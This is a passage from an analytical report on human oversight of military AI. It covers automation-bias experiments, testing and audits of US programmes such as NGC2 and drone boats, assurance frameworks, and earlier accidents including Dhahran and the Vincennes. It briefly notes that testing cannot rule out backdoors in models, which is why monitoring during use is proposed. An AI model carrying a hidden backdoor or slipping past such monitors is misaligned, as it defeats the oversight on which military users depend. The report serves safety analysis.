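| Did not switch to follow right AI advice, as a share of all trials compared | 45.1% | 44.4% |

Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians, although their figure is based on only 20 errors. The gap may be wider than the table shows, because the third row appears to include people who had already chosen the wrong answer and whom the AI could not mislead. If participants were as accurate in these rounds as in practice, civilians abandoned about 35 per cent of their right answers after wrong advice (18.2 ÷ 0.52), and cadets about 11 per cent (8.3 ÷ 0.77).

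Kahn and colleagues treat the last row as undue distrust and conclude that it was far more common than automation bias in both groups, but the figures do not support this. Only about half of the AI's advice was correct, so 45 per cent of all trials is about nine in ten of the trials with correct advice. In most of those, the cadets had probably already answered correctly and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust from the cadets' confidence in their first answer.

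They suggest that West Point's teaching on AI and high-stakes decisions helped the cadets, though they say they cannot prove it. Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Cadets switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the matched civilians barely distinguished between them. Among people in Horowitz and Kahn's sample who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake instead of creating one also rose with knowledge of AI, from about 50 per cent to nearly 70.

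But when Kahn and colleagues allowed for several differences between the groups at once, knowledge and experience of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. Something else about the cadets, such as motivation, may explain their results. Fewer than half of the cadets invited took part, so those who did may have been unusually conscientious. The civilians had also taken the test three years before the cadets, when chatbots were less familiar. An academy could find out whether AI training explains the difference by choosing at random which cadets take it first and testing everyone before the rest begin.

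*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) proposes that armed forces assess operators' training and trust, as well as the software, before fielding a system. Such an assessment would be worthwhile even if training explains only part of the cadets' advantage, because operators who do not know a system's limits have little basis for questioning it.

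### What serving officers say

In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed officers attending the US Army and Naval War Colleges for *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026). These officers are more senior than cadets, who have not yet commanded troops. He used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents judge hypothetical systems whose features vary at random, to estimate how much each feature affects trust. The officers' trust in AI for strategic decisions depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight features.

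In Lushenko (2024), *Trust but verify*, service members doubted the merits of working with AI in a hypothetical war against a power of similar strength. Lushenko varied nine attributes of the technology, covering how forces would use it, for what outcomes and with what oversight (*Trust but verify*, Modern War Institute version).

Such doubts may not protect against automation bias. Lushenko (2023) warns in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that officers can approve systems they don't trust. An officer might do so because a superior wants the system used, or because he assumes somebody else has checked it. Surveys of trust therefore cannot predict how often officers will overrule a machine, which would require recording what they do when it is wrong.

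### Fluent answers

The AI in the aircraft experiment gave only a recommendation. Language models also give reasons, and studies of civilian users reviewed in *The Decision to Verify* (2026) suggest that fluent reasons make a wrong answer harder to reject. People who received ChatGPT's explanations were less accurate when its answer was wrong. People answering medical questions with AI checked facts less and did worse. In a study of shopping research, users of an AI search tool tended to accept its first answer, even on hard tasks where it was often wrong. In another study, some chatbot users thought the chatbot was more reliable than a web search because its answers "sounded reasonable".

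Presenting answers differently can reduce the problem. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment that separated the effects of explanations, sources and inconsistencies. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while cited sources and visible inconsistencies were associated with less reliance on wrong ones. If a language model tells the invented army's staff that a tank company is gathering near a bridge, it should therefore link each reported tank to the image used to identify it. The links help only if someone opens them and can tell a bulldozer from a tank.

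Making users stop and think has had less success. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts that asked people to examine an AI's plan before using it. People prompted about the plan's assumptions were best at judging whether it contained errors. They did significantly better than people given "what if" prompts, but not significantly better than people given no prompts.

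Over-reliance also occurs outside experiments. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) used three language models to classify 1,339 entries in a public database of AI incidents. All three identified over-reliance in 147, or 11 per cent. The database contains only reported failures, so this figure does not estimate how often people rely on AI too much.

### When a reviewer is independent

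A reviewer can correct a machine only by using information that it lacked or misread. In the strike on the farm bulldozer, both reviewers consulted the same outdated database entry. As the earlier calculation showed, adding more reviewers who used that database would not have helped. A reviewer who studied the drone video might have noticed that the "tank" was a bulldozer. To learn that the depot had closed, the reviewer would have needed a source that did not draw on the database, such as a recent report from someone near the site.

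Participants in the aircraft experiment gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, whereas a targeting screen usually shows the operator the AI's label first. The experiment may therefore understate automation bias among operators who use such screens. An army could hide the label until the operator has judged the image, but doing this for every image would lose much of the time the software saves. Hiding it for a random sample would take less time and would show how often operators disagree with the model when they cannot see its answer.

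Reviewers may not have time to check every proposed target independently. Suppose three reviewers receive 90 targets an hour and a proper check takes five minutes. Together they can check 36 an hour, so if they approve all 90, at least 54 have had no proper check, however sceptical the reviewers are. Kahn and colleagues make the related point that if an army's rules require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the senior officers who wrote the rules.

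Witnesses raised the same concern in Congress on 16 September 2026, saying that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists speakers from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and two other institutions. Most worked in human rights or policy, and their testimony did not measure how well reviewers perform. But they are clearly right about any headquarters where targets arrive faster than staff can check them.

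A bill introduced in the House of Representatives that July would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, not just approve them, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). This is a better test than whether a person clicked "approve", but a non-AI source is not always independent. A person wrote the outdated depot entry, so a commander could comply by looking it up again. The requirement would be stronger if the second source also had to be recent and separate from the data behind the original recommendation.

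### Fatigue, rank, delay and habit

The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete their survey. A commentary in Small Wars Journal (2026) imagines a different reviewer, who has been awake for 18 hours, is under fire and has seconds to respond. It warns that his click may become "a ritual". Tiredness could increase automation bias because checking takes more effort than agreeing, but the aircraft experiments did not measure tiredness.

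Participants in those experiments also answered alone, with no superior waiting for their decision. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that current tests of AI models reveal little about how people use them under stress and in a hierarchy, or about how operators gradually lose their skills. A junior analyst who doubts a target may have to contradict a superior as well as the software, and may also fear the consequences of delay. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people usually blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, which would favour holding fire. But an officer whose troops are in range of an enemy launcher may expect more blame for holding fire than for striking.

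The most important thing these studies leave out is probably the effect of months of use. About half of the advice in the aircraft experiment was wrong, and an army would reject a tool that bad. If a tool is right 98 per cent of the time, a reviewer who handles 50 recommendations a day sees an average of one error a day, and may never find out which recommendation was wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

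Better software can still reduce the number of undetected errors, even when reviewers become less careful. Suppose an old tool is wrong 10 per cent of the time and its wary reviewers miss 20 per cent of the errors, so 2 per cent of all recommendations are undetected errors. A new tool is wrong only 2 per cent of the time, but its reviewers trust it and miss 60 per cent of the errors, which lowers the share to 1.2 per cent. Then the enemy changes its camouflage, and the new tool is wrong 20 per cent of the time. Until the reviewers notice, 12 per cent of recommendations are undetected errors, compared with 4 per cent if the reviewers still missed only 20 per cent of the errors.

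## Official tests and audits of military AI programmes

*Test and evaluation* is the official process of checking whether a military system works and is safe to field. It examines how the whole system behaves once an army has joined its parts, which experiments on models and on reviewers cannot show. The public record is mostly American and includes audits, a leaked memo and accounts of failed trials. Most of the faults it describes appeared where software, equipment and staff from different organisations had to work together, not inside an AI model.

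### How testing works, and what an update does to it

The American military tests its systems in two main stages. In developmental testing, engineers check a system against its written requirements, for instance by scoring a vehicle detector on images it has not seen. In operational testing, soldiers use the system in realistic conditions. According to POGO, a watchdog group in Washington, this stage assesses both whether a weapon meets its specifications and whether it will be useful in combat. A Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees operational testing. Under a 2023 directive, the office also judges whether the autonomous weapons it oversees have passed rigorous tests that account for what an enemy might do.

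The National Academies examined how well testing would work for AI in the Air Force. Testers can catch anything that pushes performance below a stated requirement, but they cannot rule out a backdoor, because nobody can try every input that might trigger it. The National Academies therefore recommend monitoring models while they are in use. Testers would make a model fail on purpose to check whether the monitor detects the failure.

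Testing whether a system meets even a simple requirement takes many trials. Suppose the invented army wants 95 per cent confidence that its detector makes a dangerous error less than once in 100 uses. If the true rate were 1 per cent, the chance of getting through *n* trials without a dangerous error would be 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5 per cent when *n* is 299. The testers therefore need 299 consecutive trials of each version without a dangerous error.

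The 18th Airborne Corps produced 62 software updates in ten months of a recent deployment, or about one every five days. The figure comes from *Defense Command and Control* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal programmes for Congress. Repeating the invented army's 299-trial test after every update would take more than 18,500 trials. Testers need to know what an update affects before they can sensibly repeat only part of a test. They can often work this out for ordinary software, but retraining a model can change its answers to images unrelated to the reason for the update.

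### The Army's command network

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is a US Army network that connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. In 2025 Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, won a $100 million contract to build a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller firms. Anduril said it had a version working in a battlefield test eight weeks later.

Reuters' *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025) describes an internal memo of 5 September 2025 on the security of the system's prototype. Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorising the prototype, found that any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever the user's clearance. The network kept no log of what users did. It also ran outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One of these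 had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others had more than 200 possible flaws each. Chiulli concluded that an enemy might gain lasting access without anyone noticing, and that the Army should treat the network as "very high risk".

The counts of flaws are the least informative part of the memo, because scanning tools flag many harmless things and nobody had yet assessed the 200. The missing log was more serious, because without it the Army had no reliable way to find out whether anyone had already misused the open access. Pomerleau's *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* quotes Chiulli's explanation, an apparent "rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight".

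Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot and said it had dealt with the problems in the normal course of development. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, said the review had helped the Army rank and reduce its vulnerabilities. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. That could be true without answering Chiulli's main complaint, because the network that joins the companies' products can let every user see everything even if each product is secure. Chiulli's published findings cover security, not whether the AI tools in the network gave correct answers.

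By August 2026, the network had more than 40 applications from over 60 suppliers, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). Forty applications form 780 pairs (40 × 39 ÷ 2), any of which might interact badly, and a 41st would add 40 more. Army officials said they now scan and review every application before it joins the network and keep scanning it afterwards. In one test, monitoring software detected unusual behaviour in an application and quarantined it automatically. These checks are a clear improvement on the network Chiulli described, although a false alarm in battle could cut soldiers off from an application they need.

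Axios describes a large exercise in the Mojave Desert, where connection problems cut some soldiers off from parts of the network. Others kept whiteboard maps because they were still learning to use their tablets. Whiteboards are slow, but they make a good backup because they do not depend on the network.

Formal tests have been encouraging but incomplete. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) summarises an Army test report on an exercise held in January and February 2026. The testers found the communication links resilient, "while not stressed to the fullest capacity". They left tests with interrupted and degraded connections, and a review of the system's vulnerabilities, to later exercises. An enemy would try to disrupt the links, so the finding is weak evidence of how they would perform in war.

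GAO was mainly concerned with schedule and cost. The Army hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032, but it had neither a schedule naming the units nor an estimate of the total cost. Congress had similar concerns. Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Seek To Fence Off Half Of NGC2 Funding* reports that the final defence bill for 2026 held back half of the programme's money until the Army explained its plans, including those for testing and integration.

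### Drone-boat trials

The US Navy had several failures in 2025 while testing small self-steering boats. In May, it was launching 30 of them when boats running Anduril's Lattice software rejected their inputs and stopped. Crews were still towing boats ashore at nine the next morning. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown*, a blog post quoting the Wall Street Journal, adds that Navy personnel complained in a follow-up report that company representatives had misguided them. In *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* (Chomsky), the company said that a software fault had affected several boats, that it fixed the fault before testing resumed, and that such problems should surface in large integration exercises.

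Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), which reprints an account from Manson's book on Maven, describes a more dangerous incident that followed on 23 June, when support boats were towing drone boats out of a Californian harbour. The drones' engines were in neutral, and their autonomy software was supposed to stay off until they were well out to sea. An operator on the dock accidentally sent a message that released one drone's safety lock. Its software, made by L3Harris, required it to keep 80 metres away from all other objects, but it was tied to the towboat. The drone sped off, swerved from side to side and capsized the towboat, whose captain could not take control. For reasons that remain unclear, it then turned towards the captain in the water, and another captain steered his boat between them.

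The distance rule made sense in open water, but a boat under tow could not obey it. The Navy's first statement, in DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, mentioned only an "inadvertent command". The operator did make a mistake, but the designers had also chosen to let one mistaken message release the lock. Engineers later added a physical button to block such commands and made the boats display their mode prominently. L3Harris said the operator was not its employee.

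In July, a drone boat stalled during another test off California. While officials tried to fix the software, a boat from a rival company hit it, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. A person with direct knowledge, cited by Reuters, blamed both the June and July accidents on human error combined with software failures, including poor communication between the boats' onboard systems and the autonomy software added to them. The Pentagon then paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million. It did not answer questions about the cause of the accidents.

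These failures show why designers can't judge a safeguard by its effect on one boat alone. Stopping when something goes wrong is a reasonable rule on an empty sea, but in a crowded exercise a stopped boat is an obstacle, and other boats need a way to detect that it has stopped.

An accident rate cannot be calculated from these reports because nobody has published the total hours or number of trials. Failures also attract more press coverage than successes. Anduril says it carries out thousands of tests a year, so a few failures would be unsurprising even in a well-run programme.

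### Audits of joint command and control

Since 2019 the Pentagon has been trying to let all its forces share data, through an effort now called Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control. The original slogan was "every sensor-to-every shooter", a goal that a senior Air Force official told GAO is now widely considered unrealistic. In April 2025 GAO reported that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide its spending or measure progress. Eight of the eleven combatant commands had large data-sharing projects of their own, and officials at several commands could not explain how their work fitted into the common plan.

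Some obstacles were technical, such as contractors' private interfaces that restrict connections to other software. Others came from secrecy rules. Once an official marks a record as closed to foreigners, the mark is difficult to change even if it was too strict. Australia and Japan cannot use the same shared network without a data-sharing agreement with each other, even if each has one with the United States. Two allied officers could therefore see different vehicles on maps that both seem complete. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of a Line of Effort in the DoD’s Implementation* (2025) recommended common standards for tagging and labelling data, and minimum standards that a capability must meet before release.

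Integration also produced large gains. US Central Command told the auditors it could identify and act on ten times as many targets in a day after adopting tools from one series of experiments. The 18th Airborne Corps had processed 55 targets a day in one operation, and its officials believed advanced AI could raise this to 5,000. But these figures don't measure how many targets were correct. If 1 per cent were wrong, processing 55 targets a day would produce about one error every two days, and processing 5,000 would produce 50 errors a day.

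GAO had already called for department-wide guidance on buying AI in June 2023. Without such guidance, each office has to decide whether to demand a supplier's test data, the right to inspect a model or notice of updates. An office that forgets to ask may discover the omission only after something goes wrong. Audits of this kind are good at finding missing plans and unassigned responsibilities, but these auditors did not try to measure how often missing plans lead to wrong strikes.

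### Assurance and readiness frameworks

Faults can also get through when different aspects of a system are approved separately. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Pentagon traditionally checks performance, safety, cyber security and ethics in isolation. In its example, security testers check a robot for ordinary software flaws, and a safety board confirms that the mechanical parts are reliable. Both approve the robot, but neither considers whether a printed pattern could fool the camera and make the robot move dangerously. NGC2 divides work similarly, with one programme manager each for applications, data, computing infrastructure and communications.

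Kapusta and colleagues, most of whom worked in the Pentagon's AI office, propose that every programme build an *assurance case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system will do its job within a defined scope without unacceptable risk. For the invented army, one part of the argument might be that no strike order relies on an outdated database entry. Somebody would have to supply evidence for that, whichever office owned the database. The programme would also need a plan for rechecking the argument after updates or changes in how the army uses the system.

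The framework in Browne and Bailey starts from Technology Readiness Levels, a scale from 1 (basic principles observed) to 9 (proven in operation). A model can reach level 7 by working as a prototype in the field and still fail on data unlike its training data. They would therefore add five criteria, each of which a system must satisfy before deployment:

- *Alignment*: the system's behaviour fits the commander's goals and rules.
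- *Justified confidence*: test results support trust in it.
- *Governance*: someone controls versions, monitors use and can shut it down.
- *Data readiness*: the data suit the mission.
- *Human readiness*: operators know how to use it and what its limits are.

Neither group tested its framework on the failures of 2025, but the requirements indicate what an assessor would have looked for.

| Failure | Assurance case | Readiness criterion | Would it have caught the fault? |
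|---|---|---|---|
| Army network open to every user, with no log | Evidence that only cleared users can see secret data | Governance | Very probably, because no such evidence could exist |
| Drone boat starts under tow | Evidence that one mistaken message cannot release the lock | Justified confidence, human readiness | Only if someone had listed the hazard |
| Drone boat hits a stalled one | Results from trials with rival companies' boats together | Justified confidence | Only if the scope included other boats |
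| Vision model fails in snow | Test results from snow, and a plan to retest | Data readiness | Yes, if planners expected snow |

The frameworks would be better at preventing failures caused by neglected duties than failures nobody foresaw. Neither defines how much risk is acceptable, which leaves the hardest decision to judgement. Browne and Bailey accept that thorough testing could delay deployment and raise costs. Kapusta and colleagues expect their approach to save time, because developers would know from the start what evidence they need. They may be right about small programmes, but they have not yet produced the templates and worked examples that would make the approach quick to use.

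### Fewer testers and shorter deadlines

While these proposals appeared, the Pentagon was reducing its capacity to test. The Department of Defense's memo *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (27 May 2025) said that the office had redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons. Military Times (2025) reports that the memo cut the office's staff from 94 to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one leader). According to POGO, the office also lost its authority to hire contractors, who had filled gaps in its expertise.

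The cut did not cause the failures described above. The first drone-boat failure came before or around the time of the memo, and the flaws in the Army's network came from decisions within that programme. Any damage from the cut would appear later, as faults that a larger office would have found. It will be hard to measure because nobody records the tests that were not run. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reviewed the changes to the office's staff and structure at Congress's request.

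*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 set up a Barrier Removal Board with power to waive any requirement on testing, contracts or hiring that is not set by law. The strategy also required the department to adopt the most advanced commercial models within 30 days of their release. In June, a presidential memorandum repeated the demand for new models within a month and made assurance one of its four pillars, but it assigned no office or money to that work.

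Thirty days allows thousands of automated tests of a language model but far fewer trials with soldiers. The Army held its Ivy Sting exercises for its new network once a month, so it might try a new model in one exercise before the deadline but have no time to repeat the trial after a repair. If the cleared suppliers together released 24 models a year, about two would be under evaluation at any time (24 × 30 ÷ 365), and each would need testing in every system that uses it.

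A waiver board also limits what the frameworks can achieve. If an assurance case is only department policy, the board can waive it, and the programmes under most pressure to deliver are the most likely to request a waiver. Kane and Chaudhry nevertheless support much of what the board did and think many of the old barriers were overdue for removal. They object that the Pentagon has not built up the staff and facilities to evaluate what it now adopts. The Pentagon also missed its own July deadline for showing first results from its priority AI projects, they note, so rules were evidently not the only cause of delay.

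### The case for speed

Soldiers can die because an army fields a useful system late. An official quoted in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* argued in July 2026 that the greatest risk was "not moving fast enough". Anduril reported that in a Colorado exercise, crews with its software fired howitzers within seconds while crews using the old system struggled with delays. The company has an interest in that comparison, but faster artillery support matters to troops under fire.

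Use in the field also reveals faults that testers miss. Anduril says Russian jamming in Ukraine cut many drones' hit rates to 10 to 15 per cent early in the war, and that its own Altius and Ghost drones struggled too. Its engineers worked beside Ukrainian units and redesigned the Ghost, and the company says the new version met higher standards in Ukraine and in US government tests. Reproducing the conditions in Ukraine on an American test range might have taken years.

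This argument is strongest for faults that people notice, such as a drone that misses or a boat that stops. More use would not reliably reveal an intruder who quietly copies the positions of friendly units, or a model that leaves tanks off the map.

Suppose a new network would save four soldiers a month through faster artillery, but its visible faults would kill one a month until engineers repaired them. Delaying it for six months of testing would lead to 18 more deaths than fielding it immediately ((4 − 1) × 6). Suppose also that there is a 5 per cent chance of a hidden intrusion that would kill 500 people in the first large battle, and that testing would find it. Skipping the test would then lead to 25 expected deaths from an intrusion, so the army should wait. At 3 per cent, the figure would be 15, and the army should field the network immediately. The decision depends on a probability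 that the Army could not have estimated well in September 2025, because its network kept no record of what users were doing.

Commanders can release different tools at different speeds. An army could release a tool for ammunition planning quickly and correct it in use, while holding back software that nominates targets or controls access to secret data. Logging and a way to undo updates should be in place before any release, since learning from use depends on them.

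### Dependence on a supplier

A system can also fail because it loses its supplier. Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through Maven in the campaign against Iran. A dispute with Anthropic led the Pentagon to order Claude's removal. Anthropic could argue that a supplier's limits guard against misuse, and the Pentagon could argue that a commander cannot depend on a company's permission in war. Who was right makes little difference to the reliability of the targeting chain, because either side could have ended the arrangement. Tests of the model's accuracy would not have predicted this.

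According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon increased the number of advanced AI suppliers cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight on 1 May 2026. This makes it less likely that a dispute with one company will leave the department without a supplier. But one supplier's model cannot simply be swapped for another's. Different models respond differently to the same instructions, and staff who have learned one model's typical mistakes have to learn another's. A replacement is ready only when someone has tested it in the system it would join. Under the 30-day rule, testers may be too busy with new models to keep their tests of the replacements up to date.

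Dependence can also move to another part of the system. The Army had hired both Anduril and Lockheed Martin to build versions of its network, partly so that it could change its mind later. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in June that the Army had chosen Anduril's Lattice software to connect data, applications and AI models as it expands the network across the force. The choice falls under a ten-year contract worth up to $20 billion. A common layer should remove many of the mismatches that the auditors criticised, but a fault in Lattice or a dispute with Anduril could affect every application at once, however many companies supply the models.

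Officials had already told GAO that they feared becoming locked into one contractor's AI software, which they saw the Pentagon using in its experiments. An army can measure that dependence in an exercise by switching off a supplier's product without warning and timing how long staff take to resume work with a tested substitute.

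## Inquiries into earlier accidents with automated weapons

Inquiries into four fatal American accidents between 1988 and 2003 left a fuller public record than exists for any recent strike involving AI. In one case, investigators recovered tapes showing which buttons many of the operators had pressed.

None of the four accidents involved machine learning. The software followed rules that programmers had written, and in one case pilots fired the missiles themselves. Engineers could look for faults by reading the program, which they cannot do with a trained model. But most of the failures were in how people passed on warnings or in what the screens showed, and a system with a trained model would still depend on both.

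### A clock error at Dhahran, 1991

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, killing 28 soldiers. It also wounded 97 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. The Patriot battery guarding the nearby air base never fired. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to a rounding error.

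When a Patriot's radar detects a possible Scud, the computer uses the missile's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where the missile will be when the radar next looks. It then examines only a window around that point, called the range gate. The system's clock counted time in whole tenths of a second, and the computer had to convert this count into seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, and the computer could keep only 24 binary digits. GAO's figures imply that each tick came out about 0.0000000954 seconds too short. Over 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, the total error was about 0.343 seconds.

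| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the window (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The distances are based on a missile speed of about 2,000 metres a second. GAO's text gives the Scud's speed as 3,750 miles an hour, or 1,676 metres a second, which would make the last figure 575 metres. At either speed, the window was too far from the missile for the Patriot to track it, since the system lost track of a Scud after about 20 hours of continuous running.

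The same error had been harmless in the use the designers expected. They built the Patriot to move every few hours and to shoot at aircraft flying at up to about 670 metres a second. After eight hours, the window for such an aircraft would be off by only 18 metres. In Saudi Arabia, crews left the batteries in one place, ran them for days and aimed them at much faster targets.

Two weeks before the attack, the Army had enough information to work out how long a Patriot could run before it failed. On 11 February, the office in charge of the Patriot's software received Israeli data showing that the window shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. The system could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50 per cent. Because the shift grew in proportion to time, it would reach 50 per cent after 8 × 50 ÷ 20, or 20 hours. Nobody did this calculation, and officials assumed that other users did not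 run their batteries for as long as the Israelis did.

They released a correction on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the window, but did not say how long was too long. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours when the Scud struck, so its crew must have last started it around the day of the warning or earlier. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the strike, because the Army needed time to arrange transport.

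A restart within the previous 20 hours would have kept the Scud inside the window, but it might not have saved the barracks. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, later noted that the Scuds of that war tended to break up in flight, which made them harder targets than the Iraqi missiles of 2003. The Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and American commanders limited what they could learn by refusing to attach portable ones, for fear of shutting the system down. The Israelis did attach them, and the data they collected revealed the fault.

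One measurement was enough to calculate a limit because the error grew linearly. Errors in a learned model rarely follow such a simple pattern. If a vehicle detector misses 20 per cent more tanks in light snow, engineers cannot calculate the figure for heavy snow from that result and have to test it. But a supplier who has done the test can still repeat the Army's mistake by telling users only that performance "may decline" in bad weather.

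### The USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

A misplaced window had also contributed to a deadlier accident three years earlier. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, which was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz, shot down an Iranian airliner seven minutes after take-off, killing about 290 people. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, published as the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Tapes from the ship's Aegis system showed an airliner climbing steadily inside its air corridor, although the crew had reported an F-14 fighter diving towards them.

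The fighter label came from a radio system called identification friend or foe (IFF), which sends a signal to an aircraft and reads the code its transponder sends back. The airliner sent a civilian code throughout. The ship's identification supervisor selected the airliner's symbol as the plane left Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian and military aircraft shared. The symbol moved towards the ship, but the area from which his equipment received codes stayed over the airport, because he had to move it by hand and did not do so for almost 90 seconds. Fogarty thought a military aircraft on the ground could have replied, since the weather was carrying signals unusually far. The supervisor saw a code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s and announced an F-14, although the Aegis computer never attached that code to the airliner.

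The reports of a dive are harder to explain, because the officers' main source was a petty officer whose own console must have shown the aircraft climbing. Two Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person convinced that an attack is under way unconsciously changes the evidence to fit. Fogarty added the simpler possibility that the petty officer may have read out the falling distance and others may have heard it as the altitude.

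The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* offers another explanation, that the crew confused two track numbers. American ships in the area were sharing their radar tracks, and in the process the computer changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131. It later gave 4474 to a US Navy jet. The captain, Will Rogers, asked about 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet. Fogarty had ruled out a confusion of tracks because 4131 never referred to two aircraft at once, but someone could still have used the old number. His timeline also shows an operator briefly selecting 4474 about two minutes before the launch, when it belonged to an aircraft 110 nautical miles away flying at 448 knots. The airliner was flying at about 380 knots. The mix-up could explain why some of the crew remembered a speed of 445 knots, but it cannot explain every report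 of a dive, because some operators said they had read low altitudes from the airliner's own track.

Several safeguards could have corrected the crew's mistake. The captain's adviser on air threats had the aircraft's true altitude on his console, but he relied on spoken reports from people he trusted. The large screens the captain used did not show altitude. An officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised a hand to show he had heard. The identification supervisor checked the airline timetable, but the flight had left 27 minutes late. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, judged that the aircraft was no threat. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, he did not pass this on because he assumed the Vincennes had better information.

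The crew also broadcast repeated warnings. Fogarty thought the airliner's pilot was probably too busy with the climb to monitor the emergency frequency, and he found the warnings unclear about which aircraft they were meant for. The crew's experience made the lack of a reply seem more threatening than it was. In the previous month, American ships in the Gulf had challenged aircraft 150 times, including 125 challenges to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners, although hundreds of airliners crossed the region every week.

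Two senior officers who endorsed the report disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a dive "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely that this one item was decisive, since an attacker could also have approached at the airliner's real altitude. Fogarty's opinions fit Crist's view better. He called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft is not hostile, and wrote that a captain relying only on the computer's data might not have fired.

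Crowe said, correctly, that Aegis had performed as designed. The crew misread good data, but the system's design made some of those mistakes easy. Fogarty recommended giving the large screens an option to show altitude and looking for a way to make the IFF equipment follow the selected aircraft.

An AI label could affect a modern headquarters much as the supervisor's announcement affected the crew. An operator tagged the track "F-14" on the large screen within about a minute, and most of the crew interpreted later evidence in light of the tag. If the tag had also shown its source, a single reading that nobody could repeat, they would have had a reason to doubt it.

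### Practical drift over northern Iraq, 1994

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The fighters were enforcing a no-fly zone that protected Iraq's Kurds. The pilots made the decision to fire, so automation is relevant mainly because it was supposed to help them identify friendly aircraft.

An Air Force accident board heard 137 witnesses, and GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997) later reviewed the board's work for Congress. Both described units whose practices were no longer coordinated. Fighters were supposed to search the zone before anyone else entered, but the helicopters were already inside. The daily flight schedule listed the helicopters' times only "as required" because their plans often changed. Pilots were supposed to switch IFF codes when they entered the zone, but Black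 Hawk crews routinely kept the outside code, and some told GAO that nobody had ever corrected them. The helicopters and fighters also used different radio frequencies.

An AWACS radar plane was meant to keep track of all aircraft. But according to the accident board president's opinion, reprinted by GAO, its crews did not routinely follow the helicopters, which they did not regard as part of the main air operation.

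The organisational scholar Scott Snook drew the idea of *practical drift* from this case. Each unit gradually replaces the written procedure with whatever works for its daily tasks, while assuming that other units still follow the rules. These differences in practice become dangerous only when the units suddenly depend on one another. Drift is hard to notice because it usually does no harm. Aircraft in the operation had flown more than 50,000 hours over more than 1,000 days without a major accident.

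On the day of the accident, the F-15 pilots twice told the AWACS crew that they had found unknown aircraft. The AWACS had been receiving friendly signals from the helicopters, at first on and off and then continuously for two minutes, but nobody aboard told the pilots. The lead pilot tried Mode IV, the most secure IFF mode, and received a friendly reply for about a second, then none. He later attributed the reply to a fault in the system.

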